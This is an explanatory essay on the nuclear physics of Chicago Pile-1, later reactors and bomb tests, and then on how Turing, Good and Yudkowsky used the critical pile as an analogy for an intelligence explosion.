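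A lattice like this may be able to sustain a reaction at full size, but a small piece of it leaks too many neutrons to run. *Enrico Fermi and the Physics and Engineering of a nuclear pile* (2008) credits Fermi with a way round the problem, which he called the exponential experiment. His group built a square column of the lattice, about 8 feet wide and 10 feet high, and put neutron sources at the bottom. They slid indium foils into slots at different heights and counted the radioactivity that the neutrons had produced in them. The neutron intensity falls with height partly because neutrons leak out of the sides, and the group could calculate that part from the width. If the intensity falls more slowly than leakage alone would make it fall, the lattice is producing more neutrons than it absorbs. The formula is

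k = 1 + L² × (2π²/a² − 1/b²)

where a is the effective width of the column, b is the height over which the intensity falls by a factor of 2.718, and L measures how far a neutron gets between its release and its absorption. The result is the k that the lattice would have at infinite size, with no leakage.

*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), a report that stayed secret until 1951, describes test pile 18, which had an effective width of 256.9 cm. If k had been 1, the intensity would have fallen by a factor of 2.718 every 57.8 cm. The group measured 62.7 cm instead, which gives a k of 1.032 when L² is 712 square centimetres.

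Fermi's group built 29 exponential piles, according to *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a survey of about 90 early piles in six countries. The table gives k for some of them, from the spring to the autumn of 1942.

| Test pile | Materials | k at infinite size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | uranium oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| 2 | pressed lumps of oxide, no cans | 0.918 |
| 9 | purer oxide | just over 1 |
| 10 | uranium dioxide in place of the earlier oxide | 1.014 |
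| 18 | dioxide in graphite from the Speer company | 1.032 |
| 27 | dioxide in purer graphite from National Carbon | 1.039 |
| 29 | uranium metal in National Carbon's best graphite | 1.07 |

Much of this rise came from removing materials that absorb neutrons. In the first pile, the iron cans and the impurities in the oxide each lowered k by a few per cent. For the second, the group pressed the oxide into lumps that needed no cans, and heated them to drive out moisture, because its hydrogen absorbs neutrons. When the group later put a 21-gram plug of paraffin wax, which also contains hydrogen, inside each 1.9 kg lump of dioxide, k fell by 1.9%, about half the amount by which k exceeded 1 in their best dioxide lattice.

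Changing from Speer's graphite to National Carbon's purer graphite raised k by only 0.007, but it reduced the volume needed for a critical pile by a third. The critical radius of a uniform sphere is πL/√(k − 1), which comes to 468 cm with Speer's graphite and 410 cm with National Carbon's, using the figures for piles 18 and 27. Fermi thought that obtaining pure enough materials in the quantities needed was probably the greatest single difficulty of the development.

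The group had only about six tons of uranium metal. They put it and the best graphite at the centre, where neutrons are most numerous, and used poorer materials further out. They planned a sphere 26 feet across, in about 75 layers. They built the pile inside a tent of rubberized balloon cloth so that, if k turned out slightly too low, they could seal the tent and pump out the air, which absorbs some neutrons. The test piles had shown that the reaction would probably work, but the designers still left a good deal of room for error.

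### The measurement that ruled out graphite in Germany

In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, tested a 110 cm sphere of supposedly pure graphite. He measured its diffusion length, which indicates how far a slow neutron travels before a nucleus absorbs it, and got about 35 cm. The correct value for pure graphite is about 50 cm. Most of the American graphite had diffusion lengths of 48 to 52 cm, and even the poorest batches, which Fermi's group used only at the outside of CP-1, had about 44 cm.

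Absorption varies as the inverse square of the diffusion length, so Bothe's figure implied about twice as much absorption as pure carbon has. Szilard estimated that graphite with twice the absorption of pure carbon would be on the edge of sustaining a reaction. Because of this factor of two in one small loss, Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite would not work.

Reed mentions speculation that Bothe's graphite contained boron and cadmium, which both absorb neutrons strongly. If so, he may have measured his sample correctly but mistakenly treated it as pure carbon. The French physicists had also built a graphite pile, at Grenoble in late 1939, and decided that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. Fermi's group at Columbia, by contrast, measured the neutron absorption of boron because it was a common contaminant. In his draft, Szilard asks for graphite with less than 0.1% ash, and separately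 for ash with little boron.

After Bothe's result the Germans gave up graphite as a moderator and relied on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted. Their last pile, at Haigerloch in 1945, had 664 cubes of uranium hanging in 1.5 tons of heavy water. The physicists watched the neutron intensity while they pumped the water in, and they had a block of cadmium ready to throw in if the reaction got out of control. The pile never reached k = 1. Reed cites a 2009 computer analysis by Italian engineers that puts its k at about 0.85.

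### Counting up to the 56th layer

In a pile with k below 1, each neutron from spontaneous fission starts a chain that dies out after an average of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. Reactor physicists call this subcritical multiplication, and it produces the steady level described in the first section. The neutron count rises steeply near the threshold, and it is hard to tell from a graph of the count where the threshold lies. The inverse of the count is much easier to use because it is proportional to 1 − k, so it reaches zero exactly where k reaches 1.

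The count also rises as a pile grows because there is more uranium and fewer neutrons escape. In theory, if k were exactly 1 for a lattice of infinite size, the intensity at the centre would increase as the square of the pile's effective radius, R. Fermi therefore corrected for the pile's growth by dividing R² by the count, A. This ratio would stay constant if k were 1, and fall to zero at the critical size if k were greater than 1.

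Construction began on 16 November. Two crews worked 12-hour shifts and usually finished two layers in each. Every night the group left an indium foil close to the centre, and in the morning they counted its radioactivity. These are some of the readings in Fermi's report:

| Layers built | Count per minute (A) | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 23 | 119 | 294 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
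| 41 | 850 | 98 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no steady level | – |

A forecast based only on the middle column would have been far too low. From layer 23 to layer 45, the count grew by 50 to 60% every four layers. Continuing this apparently steady exponential growth would give about 5,600 counts a minute at layer 57. The actual count was already more than twice that at layer 54, and at layer 57 it would have kept rising for as long as the cadmium stayed out.

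The right-hand column gives a very different forecast from the same foils. A straight line through the readings at layers 41 and 45 reaches zero at layer 55. Fermi drew a curve through all his points and read off about the 56th. The points do not lie exactly on a straight line, so a line through the readings at layers 29 and 36 would have given layer 49. That error was safer than one in the other direction, because the crew adding graphite and uranium would have expected the pile to go critical sooner than it did.

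Fermi therefore forecast the critical layer by extrapolating a trend, and towards the end he was extrapolating only a few layers ahead. He knew which quantity to plot from theory, which predicted a threshold where the inverse count would fall to zero and showed how to correct for the growing size of the pile. Popular accounts often leave out the two weeks of measurement and describe him as simply calculating that k would reach 1 between layers 56 and 57.

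The approach to the threshold was also visible well in advance, though only to people who knew how to look for it. Long before the pile reached the critical layer, the group put strips of neutron-absorbing cadmium into it so that it could not go critical by accident. Once a day they took the strips out, with precautions, to see how close the pile was to going critical.

The small test piles had also predicted the critical size well. Their combined results, weighted by each lattice's contribution to CP-1, give a critical radius of about 367 cm, and the pile went critical at an effective radius of about 355 cm. According to Fermi, the tests had probably underestimated k by 0.003 or 0.004. An error of that size hardly affected the decision to build, but it shifted the predicted critical point by several layers, so the group still needed the daily counts.

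### The afternoon of 2 December

The crew laid the 57th layer during the night of 1 December. With every cadmium strip in place, k was well below 1, and any one strip was enough to keep k below 1. Two safety rods hung outside the pile, and weights would pull them in if the intensity rose above a set limit.

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* retells the day from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb. At 10:37 a.m., with all the other rods out, Fermi ordered the last one withdrawn about halfway. The pen on the chart recorder began to climb. Fermi said the pile was not yet critical and showed where on the graph the line would level off. A few minutes later it levelled off there. He had the rod pulled out another foot, then six inches at a time, and each time the intensity rose and settled. At 11:30, with the pile still subcritical, a safety rod's trigger tripped and the rod crashed into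 the pile, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

These pauses were an effect of subcritical multiplication. A step that raised k from 0.990 to 0.995, for example, would halve its distance from 1 and double the level at which the intensity settled. The intensity also took longer to settle as k approached 1, another sign that the threshold was near.

The group started again at two o'clock. At 3:25 Fermi asked for another 12 inches and announced that this time the line would keep climbing and "not level off." The physicist Herbert Anderson remembered the clicks of the neutron counter merging into a roar, then silence as the group switched to the chart recorder. The accepted time for the first self-sustaining reaction is 3:36.

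Fermi put the pile's k, including leakage, at about 1.0006 with all the cadmium out. In the usual account, the intensity doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. That would be 14 doublings, so *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* gives the rise as about 16,000-fold.

Fermi's report does not fit this account well. It gives a doubling time of about one minute with the cadmium fully out. Later writers may have mistaken the report's "relaxation time" of about two minutes, the time to grow by a factor of 2.718, for the doubling time. The figure of 16,000 is also doubtful. The run ended at about half a watt, or roughly 2.2 million counts a minute on a foil at the centre, using the report's conversion. The foil had already reached 12,400 counts a minute at layer 54, and the reading would have been higher in the finished pile just before the pile went critical. The rise after that was therefore probably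 less than 200-fold, or fewer than eight doublings. It was either slower than in the story or lasted less than 28 minutes.

Accounts also differ on how the run ended. Reed writes that Fermi called for a safety rod, while Fermi reported that the automatic device tripped. Ten days later the group ran the pile at about 200 watts and went no higher, to keep radiation outside the building within safe limits.

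### Delayed neutrons and the margin

A reaction that doubles in a minute or so is easy to control by hand, so operators rarely used the automatic regulator. When the rod was 1 cm from its critical position, the relaxation time was about four hours. An operator could hold the power steady by occasionally moving the rod a centimetre or two, mostly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure.

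The pile was this slow because of delayed neutrons, which fission fragments emit only after undergoing radioactive decay. Three Chicago physicists, Snell, Nedzel and Ibser, had measured these neutrons by May 1942. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report) describes their experiment. They surrounded a neutron counter with 106 pounds of uranium oxide and bombarded it with neutrons from a cyclotron, then switched the cyclotron off and filmed the counter's dials as the remaining neutrons died away. They found four groups of delayed neutrons, with half-lives from 2.5 to 57 seconds, and estimated that these made up 1.0% of all neutrons, give or take 0.2 percentage points. The modern figure is 0.65%.

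In CP-1, each fission led to an average of 1.0006 further fissions, a number known as k. Prompt neutrons, which are released at the moment of fission, caused 99.35% of those further fissions, or about 0.994. With prompt neutrons alone, the reaction would have died out, so it could grow only as fast as the delayed neutrons arrived. If k had been about 0.65% above 1, prompt neutrons alone would have sustained the reaction, a state the IAEA training text calls prompt critical.

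Delayed neutrons appear 12.5 seconds after fission on average, according to *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)*, and stretch the average generation to about 0.08 seconds. With this longer generation time and k = 1.0006, the doubling-time formula from the first section gives a doubling time of about a minute and a half, reasonably close to what Fermi observed.

Without the delay, the generation time would be the lifetime of a prompt neutron. *Key Characteristics of Prompt Neutrons* gives about 0.0001 seconds for typical reactors that use slow neutrons, and

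0.69 × 0.0001 ÷ 0.0006 ≈ 0.12 seconds

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) likewise says that if a pile had k = 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, its neutron output would double every tenth of a second.

For a graphite pile like CP-1, however, the figure is probably too short. Neutrons last longer in graphite than in water because carbon absorbs so few of them. Given the absorption Fermi's group measured, a slow neutron in pure graphite would travel for about 0.011 seconds, covering about 25 metres, before a carbon nucleus captured it. In the pile, graphite accounted for only 13% of the slow neutrons absorbed and uranium for the rest, so the average lifetime was about 13% as long, or 0.0015 seconds.

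| Neutrons counted | Generation time | Doubling time at k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| prompt and delayed, CP-1 | 0.08 seconds | about 1.5 minutes |
| prompt only, CP-1 (estimate) | 0.0015 seconds | about 1.7 seconds |
| prompt only, typical reactor | 0.0001 seconds | about 0.12 seconds |

So Yudkowsky's doubling time of a tenth of a second is right for a typical reactor, but CP-1's would have been about 15 times longer. His point still holds, because CP-1's safety rods took about two seconds to go in, and nobody could have controlled even that slower reaction by moving a rod by hand.

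At its most reactive, CP-1 had used less than a tenth of the 0.65% margin. Fermi's figures imply that each of the last few layers raised k by about 0.0013, so five or six more would have used up the whole margin. The original plan had called for 18 more layers than the group built. In March 1943 Szilard advised operators to stay within the margin, between the ordinary critical mass and a larger "critical mass for instantaneous neutron emission", and close to the lower one.

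Smyth describes a typical operating pile with a k of 1.01 when all its controls are out, and with no single rod able to change k by more than 0.002. If 1.0% of neutrons were delayed, as the Chicago team had measured, withdrawing all the controls would have brought such a pile to the edge of prompt criticality. With the modern figure of 0.65%, it would have gone well past that point. A mistake with any one rod would still have used less than a third of the margin between criticality and prompt criticality.

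## 1943 to 1954: what the theory got right and wrong about reactors and bombs

Chicago Pile-1 never ran above about 200 watts. Within two years American physicists were starting a reactor designed for more than a million times that power, and by 1954 they were testing hydrogen bombs. They used the same theory of neutrons and nuclei throughout, but applied it to conditions further and further from any they had measured. They also could not bring a bomb to the threshold of a self-sustaining reaction in stages, pausing along the way, as they had with the pile.

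### Plutonium and the gun-type bomb

When a uranium-238 nucleus captures a neutron, it soon turns into plutonium-239, which splits readily. Plutonium and uranium are different elements, so separating them chemically is far easier than separating the isotopes of uranium. These captures, which had made a chain reaction in natural uranium so difficult, therefore offered a second route to a bomb.

When work at Los Alamos began, the physicists expected to use a gun design for both uranium and plutonium bombs. The gun would fire one subcritical piece into another, which seemed simpler and far more certain than the alternatives, according to Carr (2021) in *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*. In the spring of 1944, Emilio Segrè's experiments cast doubt on the plutonium gun, and by July he had confirmed the problem. Some of the plutonium-239 in a reactor captures another neutron without splitting and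 becomes plutonium-240, which often splits spontaneously. Neutrons from these fissions would have started the chain reaction before the two pieces were fully together, and the bomb would have blown itself apart early.

Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave priority on 20 July to implosion, which squeezes plutonium with conventional explosives. The physicists had understood chain reactions, but they had planned the gun around a material that existed only in tiny samples. Once Segrè had measured the spontaneous fissions in reactor-made plutonium, his colleagues could use the existing theory to see that the gun would fail, and they dropped it without building a bomb.

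### Xenon at Hanford

The chemical company DuPont built reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium in quantity. The first, B Reactor, was a 1,200-ton block of graphite with 2,004 aluminium tubes running through it to hold uranium fuel. It went critical at 10:48 p.m. on 26 September 1944 (Department of Energy, 2020). The next day it shut down on its own. In Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*, the physicist Leona Woods Marshall remembers it going "just plain dead" while everybody stood around and stared.

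Crawford Greenewalt, DuPont's technical director for the project, plotted the decline that night and recognized the pattern of radioactive decay, as he recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*. John Wheeler, who had written the 1939 theory of fission with Bohr, then identified the cause as xenon-135. Fission produces radioactive iodine, which decays into xenon-135 over several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs slow neutrons so strongly that k fell below 1 as it built up. After the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed, k rose again, and the reaction restarted.

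Wheeler had worried about this kind of problem beforehand. In the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock's Interview (1986)*, Babcock, a DuPont chemist who worked with Wheeler, recalls him calculating that fission products would do no serious harm as long as none had a cross-section above about 150,000 barns. The largest known cross-section was about 50,000 barns, so the margin looked comfortable. Xenon-135's cross-section turned out to be about 3.5 million barns, 70 times the previous record and 23 times Wheeler's limit. Babcock remembers Fermi saying that such a value was almost impossible, though Babcock doubted that Fermi had meant it quite that strongly.

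Chicago Pile-1 could not have revealed the xenon problem, because the amount of xenon depends on the rate of fission, and a pile running at 200 watts makes too little to affect k noticeably. B Reactor was designed to run at 250 million watts. A small pile could therefore show that a large one would go critical, but not that it would stay critical after a day of running.

DuPont's engineers rescued the reactor with spare capacity they had added before anyone knew about the xenon. The original design had 1,500 tubes. Babcock and George Graves, Greenewalt's assistant, had warned that the reactor would probably fall short of its design power, and the company increased the number to 2,004 just before the shielding blocks were due to ship. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* instead credits another DuPont engineer, Hood Worthington, who followed the usual chemical engineering practice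 of allowing a third more capacity than the calculations required. Some scientists had complained that the extra capacity was too cautious, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

Loading the extra tubes with uranium raised k just enough to outweigh the xenon. Physics Today reports that the reactor settled to a steady output at around 1,950 tubes, with about 50 to spare. The first irradiated fuel came out on Christmas Day. Neither the physicists nor the engineers had predicted xenon's cross-section, but the engineers had left room for unforeseen mistakes.

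### The size of the Trinity explosion

Because implosion was new and complicated, Los Alamos decided to test it before using it in the war. The test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. Its director, Bainbridge, writes in *Trinity* (1976) that the planners allowed for yields from 100 to 10,000 tons of TNT. Six days before the test, they put the most probable yield at 4,000 tons. The official figure is now 21,000 tons, more than five times that estimate and more than twice the top of the range.

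The planners had also considered the largest explosion the site could safely handle, but accounts of that limit differ. Bainbridge's report, in its scanned form, gives 200,000 tons, while the official laboratory history, Atomic Archive's *Los Alamos*, gives 20,000. If the second figure is right, the test slightly exceeded the limit.

Scientists at the laboratory also ran a betting pool on the yield. Atomic Archive records that Edward Teller chose about 45,000 tons and Oppenheimer reputedly 200. Science Musings (1992), quoting Richard Rhodes's history, gives 300 for Oppenheimer and 8,000 for Hans Bethe, head of the theoretical division. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives division, says in Nuclear Museum's *Enormous Uncertainties* that he expected about 1,000 and had no confidence in the physicists' calculations. Isidor Rabi won with 18,000, but only because he entered late, when the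 low numbers were already taken.

Physicists knew the upper limit on the yield much better than the yield itself. Splitting every nucleus in a kilogram of plutonium releases as much energy as about 18,200 tons of TNT, so the 6 kg in the device could have yielded at most about 109,000 tons. But the explosion scatters the plutonium and stops the reaction long before all of it splits, and it was difficult to estimate what share would split first. A yield of 4,000 tons would have required less than 4% of the plutonium to split. A 2006 analysis attributes about 14,500 tons of the actual yield to the plutonium, about 13% of which split, and the rest to fission in the surrounding uranium.

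Military planning may have pushed some of the estimates down. Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945) records that the officers and scientists choosing fuse settings that May agreed nobody could predict the yield accurately. They prepared for 700, 2,000 or 5,000 tons from the plutonium bomb and 5,000 or 15,000 from the uranium bomb. They preferred to assume a low yield because a bomb that went off too high would lose more of its effect than one that went off too low. But the 4,000 tons in Bainbridge's report was meant as the most probable yield, and it was much too low.

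This was a different kind of error from the one at Hanford. Bainbridge concluded that "no vital factor had been overlooked", and the sources don't indicate that the theory had left out a reaction. The physicists knew that the yield depended on how well the implosion worked, but they had little evidence of how well it would work. Two days before Trinity, a trial implosion without plutonium seemed to show that the real one would fail. Bethe then went through the data again and decided that it would probably succeed.

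The forecast was still good enough to predict a discontinuity. Grace calculates that the bomb, which yielded 21,000 tons, was 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. With a yield of 4,000 tons, it would have been about 860 times as powerful. Even with 100 tons, it would have been about 21 times as powerful, far above any earlier explosive.

### How large the explosion actually was

Fermi made the first estimate, 10,000 tons of TNT, by dropping pieces of paper as the blast wave passed and measuring how far they moved. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, soon reported between 15,000 and 20,000 tons, according to the National Security Archive. The official 1945 value was 18,600 tons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory.

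The 1945 team obtained that value chemically, by comparing the plutonium left in the debris with the products of fission to find the share that had split, according to Selby, Hanson and colleagues (2021) in *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later*. The result varied by about 20% from sample to sample because different substances condense out of a fireball at different times. Most of the useful fission products decayed within months, so nobody could repeat the measurement. The revision to 21,000 tons appears to date from 1963, when a Los Alamos chemist reinterpreted the old data using two 1946 tests at Bikini Atoll.

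Selby and colleagues found a way to measure fission products that have since decayed. Radioactive zirconium condenses from a fireball together with plutonium, then decays into stable molybdenum. This changes the natural mix of molybdenum isotopes by a few hundredths of a per cent, which modern instruments can detect. From 13 samples of trinitite, the glass that formed when the explosion melted the desert sand, the team calculated a yield of 24,800 tons, give or take 2,000.

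A more recent paper appears to contradict this. In *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026) measured radioactive caesium and plutonium in four pieces of trinitite bought from a mineral dealer, and obtained a yield of 9,100 tons, give or take 4,500. They attribute this to the plutonium core alone, so it is not an estimate of the total. They also assumed that caesium and plutonium entered the glass in equal proportions, although caesium is much more volatile, and they acknowledge that this makes the result too low. The 2021 method avoids that problem and gives a better estimate of the whole yield, which would make the pre-test forecast too low by a factor of about six instead of five.

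### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 Teller raised the possibility that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy they released heated the surrounding air enough for more nuclei to fuse, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the problem seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who directed the work in Chicago. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said in 1982 that he had not believed the idea "from the first minute" because Teller's calculations contained unjustified assumptions.

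The problem resembles the calculation of k, with energy in place of neutrons. A reaction in the air can spread only if it produces energy faster than it loses it. Fermi's group could check their figures in small test piles, but a test that ignited the atmosphere would have killed everyone, so physicists had to settle this question by calculation.

The argument survives in a secret report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in August 1946, a year after Trinity. It stayed classified until 1973. On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein says it is unclear whether the scientists used exactly the same reasoning before the test, though he thinks it was probably similar. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but he has not been able to see it.

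Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose the most dangerous value wherever they were unsure. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so the three assumed a cross-section of 2 barns, about the full geometric size of the target. Measured cross-sections for neutrons and helium nuclei striking nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn. They also assumed that every reaction would release as much energy as the most energetic of the likely reactions. They then calculated how fast the heated air would lose energy. The air's electrons would radiate much of that energy as light, which would escape without heating the air further because air is transparent to it.

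The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the air got hotter and fell to less than a factor of three at around 100 billion degrees. The three physicists thought bombs could hardly produce such a temperature in a large enough volume of air. They added that in a larger fireball, light passing through would carry off extra energy from the hot electrons. They also checked other reactions, including those of hydrogen in steam from the sea, and found that these would not change the result.

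"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" left open a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and said that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might cause worldwide contamination. It recommended further work because its argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. Teller had been more confident in October 1945, when he told Fermi that there was not the remotest chance that a hydrogen bomb would ignite the air. He added that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the conclusions had then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. Wellerstein points out that Teller wanted to make the hydrogen bomb look safe, and so had a reason to exaggerate the earlier doubts.

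The physicist Percy Bridgman objected to this approach in March 1946, before an underwater test at Bikini. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but argued that even the best minds cannot imagine everything that might happen in new territory. He wrote that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe looked "exceedingly weak". His objection to relying on a list of reactions is reasonable, since the list may be incomplete. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller's best defense against it was that hot air would lose energy by radiation whichever reaction had heated it. An unknown reaction would therefore have had to release energy faster than the air radiated it away.

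Later work strengthened their conclusion. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory calculated that no nuclear explosion could spread through the Earth's atmosphere or oceans under any circumstances. The oceans would burn only if they contained 20 times as much deuterium, or heavy hydrogen, as they do, and igniting them would still take a bomb of 20 million megatons. Wellerstein adds that weapons designers found fusion very hard to start even on purpose, which makes an accidental runaway in ordinary air still less plausible.

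### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Castle Bravo test. The designers expected about 5 to 6 megatons, but it released about 15. Its fuel contained two isotopes of lithium. As *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* explains, the designers knew that lithium-6 would yield powerful nuclear products, but treated lithium-7 as inert. Under the conditions inside the bomb, lithium-7 also reacted and added to the explosion.

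The predicted yield for Castle Bravo was off by a factor of two and a half to three, a smaller error than at Trinity. But the scientists at Trinity knew they could not predict the yield well, and their published estimates covered a hundredfold range. The Castle Bravo designers had a narrower estimate, but it left out one of the reactions, so its precision was misleading. Writers on AI risk later used Castle Bravo as an example of what a good theory can leave out.

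### How the errors compare

| Case | Expected | Found | Error | What the prediction left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium gun-type bomb, 1944 | a workable bomb | it would go off too early | the design had to be dropped | spontaneous fission of plutonium-240 |
| Hanford B Reactor, 1944 | steady running at 250 megawatts | shutdown within a day | xenon absorbed neutrons 70 times as strongly as the strongest absorber then known | build-up of xenon-135 |
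| Trinity, 1945 | most probably 4,000 tons | 21,000 tons (24,800 in the 2021 assessment) | 5 to 6 times too low | no known reaction; implosion worked better than expected |
| Ignition of the atmosphere | impossible | did not happen | none | nothing known |
| Castle Bravo, 1954 | 5 to 6 megatons | about 15 megatons | 2.5 to 3 times too low | reactions of lithium-7 |

The physicists were right about the thresholds. B Reactor went critical, and the plutonium device exploded without igniting the atmosphere. They also got the scale of the energy right, since an error of a factor of five or six is small beside a gain of thousands of times over chemical explosives. Their yield forecasts were much closer than Frisch and Peierls's 1940 estimate of the critical mass, which was off by a factor of 77.

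The physicists were much less reliable about side reactions that their calculations had omitted or treated as negligible. Xenon stopped a reactor, while lithium-7 made an explosion larger than predicted. The damage depended partly on when someone found the problem. Segrè found the trouble with plutonium in a laboratory, before anyone had built the bomb. The xenon became noticeable only at higher power than earlier reactors had reached, but B Reactor could be shut down and had spare tubes. Lithium-7's effect appeared only in the explosion itself, too late to change anything.

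## 1950 to 2013: the analogy enters thinking about AI

The British mathematician Alan Turing compared minds to atomic piles less than eight years after Fermi's group started the first one. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) argued that computers might one day succeed at the imitation game, his test of whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. He discussed an objection from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on computing, that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. On that view, a machine given an idea would respond and then go quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer.

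Turing also compared such a machine to an atomic pile below critical size. A neutron that enters the pile from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but if the pile is large enough, the disturbance will very likely grow "until the whole pile is destroyed". He thought most human minds were subcritical, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. A smallish proportion were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory. Animals seemed to him very definitely subcritical. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

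In this comparison, k is the number of further ideas that each idea produces, and the arithmetic is the same as for a subcritical pile. If k is 0.5, one idea from outside leads to 2 in total, counting the original, and if k is 0.9, it leads to 10. A machine that soon stops producing ideas may just have a low k. Lovelace's objection would then be true of the machines built so far, but would not rule out one with a higher k.

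Turing did not think he had shown that a supercritical machine was possible. He described his comparisons with the pile and the skins of an onion as "recitations tending to produce belief", not convincing arguments. He thought the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the century and trying the imitation game. He estimated that sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day, could finish a program to play the game in fifty years. But he proposed no way to count ideas, so he had no figure for the k of any mind or machine.

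His loop also lacks self-improvement. Ideas lead to more ideas, but the mind that has them stays the same, just as fission does not make uranium better at fission.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on early computers, added to the analogy the idea of a machine good enough to design a better one. He imagined that it would cost perhaps $100 million, and said that once it existed an "explosion" would clearly occur. IBM published the lecture as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959).

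He also thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". If so, there would be only a very short time between having no very good machine and having many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured research on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he expected to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good may have borrowed "critical size" from nuclear physics, but in the lecture he does not mention piles or give a figure for the size. He meant the size at which a machine becomes useful. This threshold differs from k = 1 because it could exist even if no machine ever improved another.

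The full argument appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, from 1965. Set out in steps, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

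The third step follows fairly well from the first two, but the fourth needs a further premise about how large the improvements are. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, the second improves on that by 5%, the third by 2.5%, and so on. Every machine succeeds in designing a better one, yet none is more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires gains that do not shrink like this. The philosopher David Chalmers later called the missing premise the proportionality thesis. As Yudkowsky quotes it, an increase in intelligence must yield an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

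Good did not calculate where the explosion would begin. He came closest in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good guessed that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost.

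Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but this doesn't weaken his argument, which is only about what would happen after such a machine existed. Szilard's 1934 reasoning was conditional in the same way, but he could name the quantity that had to exceed 1, while Good had no equivalent quantity.

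### Yudkowsky and the uranium pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at a small California institute devoted to the future of AI, did more than anyone else to bring the comparison with the nuclear pile into this debate. He used it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), a chapter in an Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes.

Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no theory of AI comparable to nuclear physics. In the introduction to a draft of the chapter, he wrote that AI was the hardest of the volume's risks to discuss (Yudkowsky, 2006). Researchers can estimate the danger from asteroids with statistics, and they can rule out some proposed physics disasters by calculating from "a precise, precisely confirmed model". They had no such statistics or model for AI, and he thought this made AI more worrying.

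The draft contrasts civil engineers with alchemists. Engineers can say a bridge will hold at least 30 tons because they choose a design they understand and add a safety margin. Alchemists hoped to turn lead into gold without knowing why any recipe should work. Yudkowsky places some early neural-network researchers closer to the alchemists, because they expected layered networks to become intelligent through backpropagation, a method that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors.

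Networks trained by backpropagation became the basis of the most capable AI systems, although researchers still poorly understand how they work. The lack of theory was therefore less of an obstacle to building AI than his comparison implied, but it remained an obstacle to predicting what AI would do. The Chicago pile was unusual because the theory came before the machine.

In November 2008 Yudkowsky returned to the pile during a long exchange of blog posts with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve itself quickly enough to overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* is one of Yudkowsky's posts on what could make progress abrupt. In a cascade, one development leads to another of a different kind. Farming, for example, led to regular trade, which led to records of debt,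 which led to writing. In a cycle, the same step repeats, and its output becomes its next input.

Yudkowsky used the nuclear pile as an example of how a cycle can produce abrupt change even though the same thing happens every time. Neutrons behave the same way whether k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is 0.9994 or 1.0006, but the reaction settles down at the first value and keeps growing at the second.

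The pile refutes the claim that a regular process with smooth inputs must have smooth results, since one counterexample is enough. It is much weaker as evidence about AI, because many cycles have no sudden break, and the pile does not show whether AI research has one. Yudkowsky himself called the analogy "inexact" and left it as an exercise for the reader.

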